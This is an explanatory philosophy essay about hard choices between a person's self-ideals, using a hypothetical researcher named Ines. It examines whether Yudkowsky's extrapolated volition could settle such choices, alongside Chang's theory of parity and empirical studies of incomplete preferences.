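# Hard choices between a person's ideals of who to become, and whether extrapolating their volition can settle them

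## Two ideals of oneself and the idea of extrapolating what a person wants

In philosophy, a hard choice is one in which each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The usual examples are choices between careers, partners or places to live. Some hard choices concern self-ideals, which are people's ideas of the kind of person they want to become. Someone can sincerely hold two self-ideals and be unable to live by both.

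Extrapolated volition comes from a different literature, on advanced artificial intelligence. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished they were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed the idea in 2004 while trying to say what a superintelligent machine should do. The definition doesn't require a machine, though. A friend who finds no orange juice in the refrigerator and brings you lemonade is already extrapolating what you want. If a person cannot tell which of two ideals to live by, an obvious suggestion is to work out which one they would pick under the conditions in the definition and let that decide.

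### Ines

Ines, a hypothetical 33-year-old who studies glaciers, has two ideals of herself. In one, she is always there for her sister, a friend from school, and her father, whose hands have begun to shake. In the other, she devotes herself to research wherever it leads, which in her field means spending seasons on the ice, moving between universities, and still thinking about problems at dinner.

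Both ideals are sincere and her own, and she would keep each even if nobody ever knew she had it. She has made sacrifices for both. Two years ago she gave up a place on an expedition to stay with her sister after an operation, and last spring she took a post a long flight from home for the sake of one data set. She resented neither choice. She is ashamed when she lets her father's call go unanswered, and ashamed in a different way when she coasts on old results.

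The two ideals conflict because of the words "always" and "wherever". Ines could do a moderate amount of research and visit often, and that may well be a good life, but it would be a third option that fully meets neither ideal. People could count on her most weeks but not always, and she could not follow her research anywhere that made the flight home too long. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) calls this incompatibility, a point she traces to Isaiah Berlin. A person cannot fully realize both values, so achieving one means giving up some of the other. Chang also gives an example close to Ines's, a thrilling job in a city far from one's friends. If neither exciting work nor intimacy can make up for the loss of the other, the person loses something either way. That loss alone does not make a choice hard, since it can occur even when one option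 is plainly better all things considered.

The best-known precedent is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student has good estimates of how much he could contribute and how miserable his mother would be, yet still finds neither option better. Wang adds that tossing a coin seems wrong for this choice, but not for one between Lisbon and Barcelona. Unlike the student, who is choosing what to do next, Ines is choosing whom to become, so the ideal she adopts may affect how she later judges the one she gave up.

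### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a diamond in one of two boxes. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is for box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

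Yudkowsky offers four ways of saying what went wrong when Fred chose box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably wish he had chosen box B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because of a guess. He would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Treated as tests of what Fred wants, all four favor B, because he knows he wants the diamond, it is already in one of the boxes, and his only mistake is a false belief about which one. For someone who is unsure what they want, the four tests could give different answers.

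Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so Yudkowsky needs a procedure for estimating it, which he calls a dynamic. It starts from a model of the person's mind, adds whatever else the helper knows, and returns an estimate of what that person would want. The dynamic approximates an imaginary series of upgrades, such as inserting new knowledge into the person's mind, having them think for a year, or seeing what their opinion is after fifty more years of growing up. He groups the upgrades under short phrases, three of which concern a single person.

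"Knew more" applies to the case of the boxes. "Thought faster" covers a person who wants to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but, after another week's thought, would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this phrase to include thinking better.

Yudkowsky illustrates "were more the people we wished we were" with a darker example. Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a rationalization for his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The celestial beings are a myth, but Fred's hope of being free of hatred would survive his finding that out and would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred were reduced, as he himself would wish, he would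 be horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

This third upgrade takes its direction from a self-ideal, and Fred makes it look easy because he has only one. He does not also dream of becoming a better hater. Ines has two self-ideals, and the instruction to make her more the person she wishes she were leaves open which person that is. (Yudkowsky saw that extrapolating such wishes could widen the range of outcomes as well as narrow it.)

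He gives names to three ways in which an extrapolation can be uncertain, contradictory or remote:

- Spread is the degree to which an extrapolation yields several probable outcomes instead of one. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because of quantum chance, because of facts that nobody has, or because the calculation is too long to carry out.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain.
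- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the thing would look obvious. At long distance you would find it blankly incomprehensible. Your actual decision is ground zero.

Box B is a short distance from Fred, and sparing Steve is a medium distance away. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would count sparing Steve as a short distance too, so distance depends partly on what is familiar. All three terms describe the extrapolated wants, not how good the banana is. A helper could predict a person's future wants with no spread and still not have shown which option was better.

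In a post on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 trace the idea's philosophical history from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton. In 1986 Railton identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they saw their situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Muehlhauser and crazy88 also distinguish idealized agents from extrapolated ones. An idealized agent has certain perfections, such as unlimited speed of thought, however it came by them. An extrapolated agent is what a particular person would become by going through specified changes, and it need not be perfect. Yudkowsky's proposal uses extrapolated agents, so any verdict it gives about Ines has to be reached through changes that start from her as she is.

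### One person or all of humanity

The word "coherent" in Yudkowsky's title adds a further step, which is to combine the volitions of different people. He proposed that a superintelligence should act on coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, meaning the wishes on which the extrapolated volitions of humankind strongly agree. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%. This weighing between people doesn't bear on Ines, whose two ideals belong to one person. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call the single-person stage Personal CEV and the stage that combines people Global CEV, and note that the global one may depend on at least partly solving the personal one. According to LessWrong's wiki, people often say "CEV" when they mean only what an idealized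 version of a single person would want.

Yudkowsky argued against building on individual volitions for reasons of machine design. He thought people who start with a collective procedure could later vote to give everyone an individual one, but not the reverse. His argument doesn't address whether anyone can extrapolate one person's volition. The word "coherent" also doesn't imply that one person's volition will be consistent. In comments on the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky allows for several possible volitions "even within a single person".

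One phrase from the collective definition, "had grown up farther together", does matter for Ines. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell. One of Ines's ideals is entirely about other people, so an extrapolation that left them out would hardly be neutral between her two ideals.

The 2004 text needs some care as a source, because partway through it Yudkowsky announces, "This essay is already obsolete!" He had changed his mind in two days, but only about part of the proposal. He had proposed rules for how much agreement among people should be required for a given degree of influence over the future, and he now thought these might lock in the programmers' first design. He moved them from the design to a list of things that people might later choose. He did not change the account of knowing more, thinking faster and becoming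 who one wished to be. But he had also called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and expected to replace them, so they are more useful as names for three kinds of trouble than as quantities that anyone knows how to compute.

Yudkowsky later restated the idea for the explanatory site Arbital in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which he and others last revised in August 2023. It lists three directions of extrapolation for an individual: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and more reflectivity, which means knowing oneself better and to some degree having more self-control. The list no longer includes the wished-for self, but he returns to it in a parenthesis. There he concedes that self-control raises Ines's original problem of which parts of a person should get to control which others.

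### Better with respect to what

To ask which of two ideals is better, one has to say in what respect. Chang compares "better" with "greater". One stick can be greater than another in length or mass, but it makes no sense to call it simply greater. Likewise, X is better than Y only with respect to some V, which is whatever matters in the comparison. She calls V the covering consideration. Two careers may be hard to compare with respect to well-being but easy to rank with respect to economic security.

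An answer that uses the wrong V does not help someone choose. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of papers, Chang imagines a piano competition in which the judge gives first prize to Anastice over Beatrice because Anastice played the judge's favorite Chopin. Beatrice can fairly object that the prize should depend on musical talent. Similarly, someone who cannot tell whether a Hitchcock film or a Bach concert would be more pleasurable may decide by novelty instead, but they are then making a different choice.

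For Ines, the covering consideration is goodness as a life for her, which includes closeness, being someone others can rely on, discovery, the use of a rare ability, and more. The first ideal is easily better for comforting her father, and the second is easily better for advancing what humanity knows about ice sheets, but neither comparison settles which life would be better for her.

Philosophers disagree about how much content such a consideration has. James Griffin, Joseph Raz and others treat a phrase like "prudential value" as only a label for a group of values that already have some order. Chang replies that the order depends on a substantive view of what makes a life go well, so accomplishment may seem to outrank pleasure, but not to someone who thinks a good life is one of pleasure and luxury. If Chang is right, Ines has a further problem. Each of her ideals includes a view of what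 makes a life good, so the content of "goodness as a life for me" may depend on which ideal she judges from. A helper who fixed that content before extrapolating what she wants might already have made the choice for her.

Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Things are incommensurable when they lack a common unit of measurement. The word goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. Things are incomparable when no positive relation holds between them with respect to the covering consideration. A positive relation, such as "better", "worse" or "equally good", describes how things stand to each other, not merely how they do not. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. As Chang puts it, one alternative can be morally better than another without being better "by 2.34 units".

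So the lack of any exchange rate between an evening with her father and a season of ice measurements shows only that Ines's ideals are incommensurable. One of them may still be better. Incomparability would be more serious, because many philosophers believe that nobody can justify choosing one incomparable option over another and that all one can do is plump for one. (Chang herself defends a fourth positive relation, parity, for comparable options of which neither is better and which are not equal.)

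Other authors use the words differently. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, and Wang call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Such options may or may not be incomparable in Chang's sense.

Extrapolation could settle Ines's choice only if there were a fact for it to find about which life is better for her. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe Personal CEV as a technique for learning what is of value to someone, not a definition of it, and such a technique presupposes a fact to be learned. The boldest claim of this kind is in LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition as a moral theory, which holds that what is right for a given person at a given moment is a fixed "logical constant", the result of running the extrapolation on that person. Nobody can run it perfectly, so the person remains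 uncertain what the result is. If the same is true of which life is better for Ines, she is in Fred's position, but with a box that is much harder to open. The fixed result might, however, be that neither life comes first. Yudkowsky in 2004 was less confident that an answer already existed. He thought it quite unlikely that one grand theory would settle moral questions, and expected people to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". Chang has gone further, arguing that by committing to an option, a person can give it a value for them that it did not have before. Is there a fact about which ideal would be the better life for Ines that extrapolation could find, or is the matter open until she commits?

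## Checking that the choice is hard and not just uninformed

Working out what a person would want if they knew more helps most when they lack knowledge, as Fred did with his two boxes. Ines may lack knowledge too. She may instead know enough but be afraid to act on it, or her choice may really be hard because neither life is better than the other. These situations can feel the same to her, so it makes sense to try to tell them apart before extrapolating her volition.

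### Simpler explanations to rule out

Ines should first set the covering consideration, goodness as a life for her, and then keep to it. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows a covering consideration to be just a list. Someone comparing careers can list salary, the interest of the work, the company and time left for family, and stipulate that "goodness as a career" means all of those. Ines can draw up such a list from both of her ideals without deciding how much each item counts.

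Next she should ask whether she has to choose at all. If she thinks the moderate life of some research and frequent visits is better than both of the others, she doesn't need to rank them. She could also pursue the ideals in turn, spending ten years on the ice and then going home. Her father's shaking hands make that order risky, and if she goes home first, she might have no research post to come back to. If either order still looks good to her after she weighs those risks, her problem is mostly one of timing.

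Ines may also be torn because she lacks facts. She does not know what is causing her father's tremor, but she can consider each possible diagnosis before a doctor gives her one. If she would go to the ice after learning the tremor was harmless, but go home after learning it was a degenerative disease, she is uninformed and should wait. If she would be just as torn after either diagnosis, her choice does not depend on it. (This only works for facts she can think of, so a better-informed helper could still surprise her.) *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) draws a similar distinction in economics. Someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies may be unsure how likely they are to fall ill, or unsure how much risk they can stand. Information about illness helps only with the first problem.

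Fear and weakness of will can also be mistaken for a hard choice. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) sets aside the case of someone who must cut off an arm to survive, because that person knows which option is best and only finds it difficult to do. Ines can ask herself which life she would pick if someone else had to tell her father or her department. If an answer comes at once, she already has a view about which life is better and dreads telling them.

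### The small improvement argument

Suppose Ines has done all this and still cannot say which life is better. The two might be equally good, in which case either would do. The small improvement argument is a way to tell a hard choice from a tie. Chang states it using two options, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A, A+. Each step compares options by the same covering consideration.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
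2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Line 4 depends on a principle that Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality. If two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. A+ is better than A (premise 2), so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. That contradicts premise 3, so A and B cannot be equally good. Similarly, if two people are equally tall and one puts on thicker soles, that person is now taller than the other.

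Chang's example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try the cold, tart sorbet and the warm, sweet pie, and judge that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but when you try both again, the pie still does not taste better than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the cream would have put the pie ahead.

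For Ines, let A be the life of research in a particular post and B the life of always being there for her father, her sister and her friend. She judges neither to be better. Now the university offers the same post with a technician who keeps the ice drill running. She would lose fewer days to repairs, which makes the research life a little better for her. After thinking about it, Ines judges that it is still not better than B. If that judgment is sound, her ideals were never tied, because the improvement would have broken a tie.

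She can run the test again with the improvement on the other side, say a flat in her father's street instead of one across town. She has already found that the research life with a technician is not better than the family life, so the research life without one is not better either. Suppose she now finds that the family life with the nearer flat is not better than the research life. Then the family life with the flat across town is not better either, and the two rounds together also support premise 1. This assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

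Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 described a case in which you prefer neither of two options in terms of utility. If one of them then gains some other value, such as justice, you may still prefer neither, though you are not indifferent between them. Twenty years earlier, the statistician Leonard Savage had used related premises as a behavioral test to distinguish preference from indifference, but he drew no conclusion about incomparability. In 1986, Joseph Raz recast de Sousa's argument in terms of rational judgments rather than preferences, and two years later Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicts between moral requirements.

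Raz's best-known example is a school-leaver with a place at a prestigious law school and a good chance of making it as a professional clarinettist. In Makins's retelling (*The balance and weight of reasons*, 2023), neither career seems better, and adding £100 to the lawyer's salary doesn't change that. Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. The argument alone doesn't show this, because it only rules out one career being better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. Chang thinks a fourth relation may hold, and others think "better" is merely vague in such cases.

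### The view that one ideal is better and nobody can tell which

All three premises are judgments about value, and people can get those wrong. Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans raised this objection against Raz and Sinnott-Armstrong. They argue that Ines isn't justified in saying that neither life is better. She can say only that she doesn't know how they compare, and one may well be better, or the two may be exactly equal. If so, she is like Fred, and she would see the answer if she knew enough.

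Chang's first reply relies on first-person authority. On some questions, a person's own judgment settles the truth, give or take a margin of error, as long as they are functioning normally. One such question is which of two desserts tastes better to you right now. Suppose you have tasted both, know everything relevant, and judge that neither tastes better. Anyone who insists that one does must hold that you can't know your own present taste. A skeptic might object that your memory of the first taste has faded by the time you try the second. Jeff McMahan told Chang that this had happened to him with whiskeys. She suggests comparing two dresses, since you can see both at once.

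This is convincing for desserts and dresses, but Ines cannot try both lives before choosing. Chang herself has a skeptic object that we have no such authority over which of two life paths would make us happier. Her later paper tries to extend the reply to weightier matters, using a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. She argues that you have authority over which hurts more, and could judge that neither does even though they are not equally painful. But someone making that choice has to predict what a year of headache will be like, and people can mispredict their own pain. Ines faces the same problem with a longer prediction, since she has to compare thirty or forty years of two different lives.

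A second reply does not rely on first-person authority. An appointments committee compares two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent they have shown in their published work. The members read everything, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not merely a lack of evidence that either philosopher is ahead. Anyone who thinks the members are mistaken must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. That demand is fair, but the committee chose to judge past work because future promise is hard to predict, and a choice between lives is mostly about the future. Ines has some past evidence, including the expedition she gave up and the post she took, but much less than the committee has.

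Chang also argues that the objection sets too high a standard. On your way to work, you wonder whether you turned off the kitchen lights. You don't strictly know that you did, but you are confident enough that it would be irrational to miss a meeting by turning back just to save some electricity. Chang calls this practical certainty. It requires more confidence when more is at stake, so you would need to be far surer that you had not left a baby in the car. She thinks people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal, though she grants that this gets harder as the stakes rise. A choice of whom to become has about the highest stakes there are, so practical certainty is especially hard for Ines to reach.

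Chang's remaining argument doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. It starts with a research life so poorly paid that it is clearly worse than the family life, and adds money a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. With lives this different, it seems that one dollar could never take the research life from worse to better, so some version in between, X, must be neither. If X and the family life were equally good, then X plus fifty cents would be better than the family life and X minus fifty cents would be worse. One dollar would then take the research life from worse to better, which we said it could not do. So X is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the family life. This argument resembles the old puzzle about how many hairs make a man not bald, so it may not work. If it does, it shows that such pairs exist, but not that Ines's pair is one of them.

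Makins gives a reason to be careful about applying conclusions from choices between desserts to choices between lives. He distinguishes the balance of a person's reasons, meaning which option they favor and by how much, from their weight, meaning how much is at stake in total. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but would take the chocolate if it came with £100. He also prefers living in the Yorkshire town of Otley to living in London, and £100 would not change his mind, even though that preference is a close call. The differences between Otley and London don't explain this, because £100 would not make him choose Ilkley, a similar town nearby, over Otley either. The same amount of money has less effect on his preference when the reasons on both sides are heavier.

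Makins accepts that hard choices exist and uses the distinction to explain why some are harder than others. But his point also helps the skeptic. Suppose that the family life is better for Ines by a moderate amount that she cannot detect. Adding a technician for the ice drill would barely change that difference. She would give the answers that the small improvement argument relies on, but she would be wrong to judge that neither life is better. A choice between desserts leaves little room for a hidden difference of that size. Chang's replies therefore make a strong case that some choices are hard without anyone being ignorant, but a weaker case that a given choice between whole lives is one of them.

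### Experiments on how people judge

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested whether non-philosophers make the judgments in the argument. They recruited paid participants online and asked 99 of them to imagine choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. They then added two holidays to the legal career and asked again. Finally, they asked whether the legal career with the holidays was better than the same career without them. Another 97 people answered the same questions about two similar law firms.

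For the law firms, 92 people said at first that neither was better, but 78 of them judged one better once the holidays were added. For lawyer and artist, 42 people said at first that neither was better, and only 9 of them changed their minds when the holidays were added. Of the 33 who still favored neither career, 20 agreed that the holidays made the legal career better than it was without them, so 20 of the 99 participants accepted all three premises. Most of the rest had thought one career better from the start, so they didn't face a hard choice. In a second study, participants compared going out with friends and doing sports, with a dollar as the improvement, and about one in six accepted all three premises. So some people other than philosophers do judge this way, but they are a minority even for a standard example.

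Messerli and Reuter describe these people as violating transitivity, but they needn't be making a mistake in reasoning. They can consistently hold that "better than" is transitive, because the relation that fails to carry over from one pair to the next is "neither better nor worse than". The argument gives a reason to expect that failure.

The researchers also considered whether ignorance could explain the pattern. They reply that careers are hard to predict, but most people know what an evening with friends or an hour of sport is like, and the pattern was much the same for those choices. They also don't think people were unsure which option they slightly preferred, because the added incentive should then have settled the choice. That second reply works only if the incentive was bigger than the difference people couldn't see.

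In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) asked 151 participants to name pairs of drinks, events or courses of study where they could not say which was better. The improvement was a 5% discount. Among those still undecided after the discount, 17 of 29 agreed that it made a course of study better, but only 6 of 21 agreed for a drink and 3 of 14 for an event. The importance of the choice seemed to matter, so they ran another study about living abroad, with an extra dollar a week as the improvement. Of those still undecided, 52% said the dollar made 25 years in a country better, compared with 33% for a single year, a difference just short of statistical significance.

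They also tested the idea that a hard choice is one where tossing a coin feels wrong. Participants accepted a coin toss about as often in hard choices as in ties. For courses of study, 15 of 29 accepted one in hard choices and 14 of 25 in ties. Their willingness depended on how much was at stake. Three quarters would toss a coin to settle a choice about one year abroad, and half would if the choice were about 25 years. If Ines recoils from tossing a coin, that shows how much she cares about the choice, and she might recoil just as much if the two lives were equally good.

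Economists study the same thing as incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti had 639 people compare gambles that paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm estimated their preferences from their rankings and could use the estimate to choose a gamble that would be played out for money. It ignored every "don't know", so nobody had a reason to guess. In all, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, though only in about 3% of all comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% did so at least once.

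Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of this. Of the people who were sure of their estimate of the odds, 36% still answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. Telling people the odds outright hardly changed the share. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main cause is unsettled tastes. But when asked why they had given that answer, 75% of people said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the two. A defender of the ignorance view could say that the first group had a preference but hadn't found it.

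Confident answers were not very reliable either. The experimenters also made people choose without a "don't know" option, and 95% reversed at least one preference they had stated as definite when they had that option. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people had answered "don't know". Some reversals may be plain error, but Ines should still ask herself the same question in different weeks before she trusts a firm answer.

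*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) studies a case where ignorance is certainly the cause of the difficulty. Its 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. One shape really is larger and everyone wants to win, so tastes play no part. Subjects could value each bet with a single probability or a range, and could also randomize between the bets. In 30% of the rounds where they randomized, even very general models of complete preferences could not account for their choices. One pair of squares and one pair of rectangles had almost the same areas, and subjects found the larger shape about equally often in each (58% of the time for squares, 55% for rectangles). Yet they gave at least one range in 54% of the rounds with rectangles, compared with 32% of those with squares. Half of the subjects treated the bets on squares as an even chance, compared with 18% for rectangles.

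Judging a rectangle requires combining two lengths, while a square has only one to judge. Having to combine them seems to have made people less able to rank the bets and less inclined to treat them as a tie, although there was a correct answer. This is awkward for Chang's claim that careful people have positive evidence when they judge that neither option is better, because people can make what looks like a very similar judgment when they fail to see a correct answer, at least when the judgment is quick and visual.

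In the survey closest to Ines's situation, Burone and Decancq (2026, *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their whole lives, described by income, health and social relations, with alternative lives. Of these adults, 26% answered "Don't know" at least once. They took longer to respond, which suggests that they weren't just clicking through. Burone and Decancq leave open whether the cause is the difficulty of unfamiliar trade-offs, preferences that people are still forming, or a real lack of any common measure between parts of a life.

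### Improvements that spoil the test

An improvement can be too small to notice. One more grain of sugar makes tea sweeter without making it taste any different, so it cannot help anyone judge whether A+ is better than A. Chang solves this by making the improvement bigger, with two dollops of cream and an extra pinch of cinnamon.

People can also overlook an improvement because of what they have just been thinking about. Reuter and Messerli asked a separate group only whether a discounted drink, event or course was better than the same one at full price, and between 85% and 91% said yes. Far fewer said yes among those who had first puzzled over a hard choice. So Ines should ask whether the technician improves the research life before she thinks about her father.

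Offering a bigger improvement also helps to check whether she has missed that one life is better. After the offer of a technician, one life could still have a lead that she hasn't detected. If her own laboratory and twice the funding also fail to settle the choice, any lead she has missed would have to be very large, and it becomes harder to believe that she missed it. A big enough improvement will probably settle the choice, but that doesn't undo the earlier result, because an improvement counts as small if it leaves the choice unsettled.

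Other improvements are irrelevant to the comparison. Chang complains that many versions of the argument add an arbitrary "sweetening", such as a dollar or a beach vacation. Suppose the research post came with a free week at the beach, which is not on Ines's list. The post might then be a better package, but it would not be a better life by her covering consideration. Premise 2 would be true only in a different sense of "better" than in premise 3, and the argument would fail. A medal would also be a doubtful choice, because Ines would keep both ideals even if nobody ever knew she had them. The technician is a safer choice, because a working drill gives her more discovery, which is on her list.

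## Telling options on a par from options that are incomparable or vaguely ranked

Suppose Ines has taken the small improvement test and ignorance does not explain her answers. She cannot truthfully say that either life is better for her, or that the two are equally good. The remaining possible explanations are that the lives are incomparable, that they are on a par, and that "better" is too vague to rank them.

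If the two lives are incomparable, the sentence "The research life is the better life for Ines" is false, and so is every other sentence that says how they compare. If they are on a par, that sentence is still false, but "The two lives are on a par" is true. If the ranking is vague, the first sentence is neither true nor false, just as "Herbert is bald" is neither when Herbert has lost about half of his hair.

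### Incomparability

Raz treats the result of the small improvement test as the mark of incomparability, but he thinks people can still choose reasonably between incomparable options. As Chang (2012) reconstructs his argument in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, people usually have several options and could reasonably take any of them. Exact ties are too rare to account for this, so the reasons for those options must often be incomparable. Raz calls such options rationally eligible, meaning that a person has sufficient reason to take either. Someone offered a pear or a banana can have the one they want. On this view, Ines has sufficient reason to choose either life, and if she wants to go to the ice, she can go without having shown that it is the better life.

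Raz has another reason to expect incomparability, which Andersson and Herlitz describe in their edited collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He thinks some relationships consist partly in refusing to trade them. Part of being married, for example, is believing that time with your spouse is not for sale. Ines might feel the same about her father. But she does weigh her family against her work, and she has already made sacrifices on both sides without becoming any less a sister or daughter.

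In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues in three ways that incomparability is the wrong explanation. She assumes throughout that people can make hard choices rationally.

Chang begins with people who have faced a hard choice and concluded that they had most reason to take one option. If the options were incomparable, it is unclear what could support that conclusion. Raz can answer that a person choosing between a pear and a banana wanted the pear. Chang replies that if the want mattered from the start, it was already among the considerations that left the two incomparable, and counting it again is no more justified than counting the banana's potassium twice. If it didn't matter from the start, bringing it in changes the question. Ines's longing for the ice is presumably among her considerations already, so it cannot also break the deadlock.

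Chang (2012) considers a more charitable reading, on which a want works like an intention. Once you intend to have the pear, taking the banana for no reason would be irrational. This reading avoids counting anything twice, but it treats incomparable options exactly like equally good ones, and she thinks the difference should show up somewhere in what people do.

Her next argument pairs each way that options can compare with a suitable response. If one option is better, you should choose it. If they are equally good, you can rationally pick either, perhaps by flipping a coin. If they are incomparable, you have no rational guidance and can only "plump" for one, which means selecting it arbitrarily, outside the scope of reason. Sartre thought his student was in that position. Chang finds it hard to say what kind of act plumping for a career would be. It is not a reflex, like grabbing a branch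 as you fall down a cliff, or an outburst, like throwing a computer across the room. People who go into law can usually give a reason, such as financial security.

Finally, Chang rejects the principle that a choice is justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than the alternative. This principle would justify choosing either of two incomparable options, but only because neither can be worse if the two cannot be compared. Similarly, brushing your teeth is legal only because no law covers it. Practical reason, unlike the law, covers every intentional action, so Chang thinks that the lack of a verdict from it cannot justify a choice.

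The last two arguments depend on the view that a justified choice needs a comparison, which Raz denies. Andersson and Herlitz describe a proposal by the economist Amartya Sen that also conflicts with this view, because it counts a choice as rational if the chosen option is not worse than any alternative. The argument about people's conclusions works only if those conclusions are rational, but Ines might merely feel afterwards that she had most reason to do what she did. Chang gives people who believe that reason guides their largest choices a motive to look for another explanation, but she doesn't show that Ines's two lives are comparable.

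### Parity

Raz infers that two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. This inference assumes what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. She asks readers to imagine people who recognize only "better" and "worse", and who call two things incomparable whenever neither is better. These people have overlooked "equally good", and perhaps everyone else has overlooked a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". Two things are on a par if they are comparable with respect to some covering consideration, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

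To explain what such a relation could be, she describes differences in value by whether they favor one side and whether they have any size.

| How two options relate | Does the difference favor one of them? | Is its size above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value, not even a zero one | |

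The difference in tastiness between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud is large and favors the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. Chang says there is plainly some difference in tastiness between the sorbet and a slice of apple pie, but the difference favors neither.

A difference in weight always makes one thing heavier, but Chang thinks two things can differ in value without either being better, because value has qualities as well as quantities. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure overall than a generous slice of pie. With a proper bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice, the amounts no longer make either dessert better, but the pleasures are still very different in kind. If Ines's two possible lives are on a par, then closeness and discovery make them good in very different ways, and neither life is better overall.

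According to Chang, two options are on a par if they differ greatly in kind and are in the same neighborhood overall, like two student papers that both deserve a B. She concedes that one B paper can still be better than another, and suggests using finer neighborhoods, such as B-plus and B-minus. This doesn't help Ines much, because by Chang's account two options are in the same neighborhood only when the difference between them favors neither. Ines would need to know that neither life is better before she could tell that they are in the same neighborhood.

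Nothing is on a par with itself, and two options that are each on a par with a third need not be on a par with each other. For example, the research post can be on a par with the family life whether or not it comes with a technician, even though the post is better with one. Comparing the two lives feature by feature might not show which is better either. Chang says that if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one need not be better overall.

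### The chaining argument

All this shows at most that parity makes sense. To show that some things are on a par, Chang needs two items that are comparable even though none of the three familiar relations holds between them. Her chaining argument uses Mozart and Michelangelo, with creativity as the covering consideration.

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
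2. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. A line of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small amount in a single respect.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
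5. So Mozart is comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, then with the next one, and eventually with Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, although none of the three familiar relations holds between them.

For Ines, the line could start with a miserable research life of one short contract, no trips to the ice and one paper that nobody reads. That life is clearly worse for her than the family life, so the two are comparable. Each later step improves the research life a little, first with a week in the field, then a better data set, then a longer contract, until it becomes the post she is considering. If no single improvement can make two comparable lives incomparable, that post is comparable with the family life too.

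Chang limits premise 4 to cases where people balance one consideration against another. The premise fails where they compare things by a rule instead. Many economists from the 1930s on held that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's, but they could still call an outcome better if someone gained and nobody lost. If one outcome gives you 10 units of well-being and me 9, and another gives you 9 and me 10, the two are incomparable by that rule. If your 9 then rises to 10, the second outcome is better, so a small change has made them comparable. Ines doesn't seem to follow a rule like this. The miserable research life contains a little more research than the family life, yet she ranks it lower, so she must be balancing one consideration against another.

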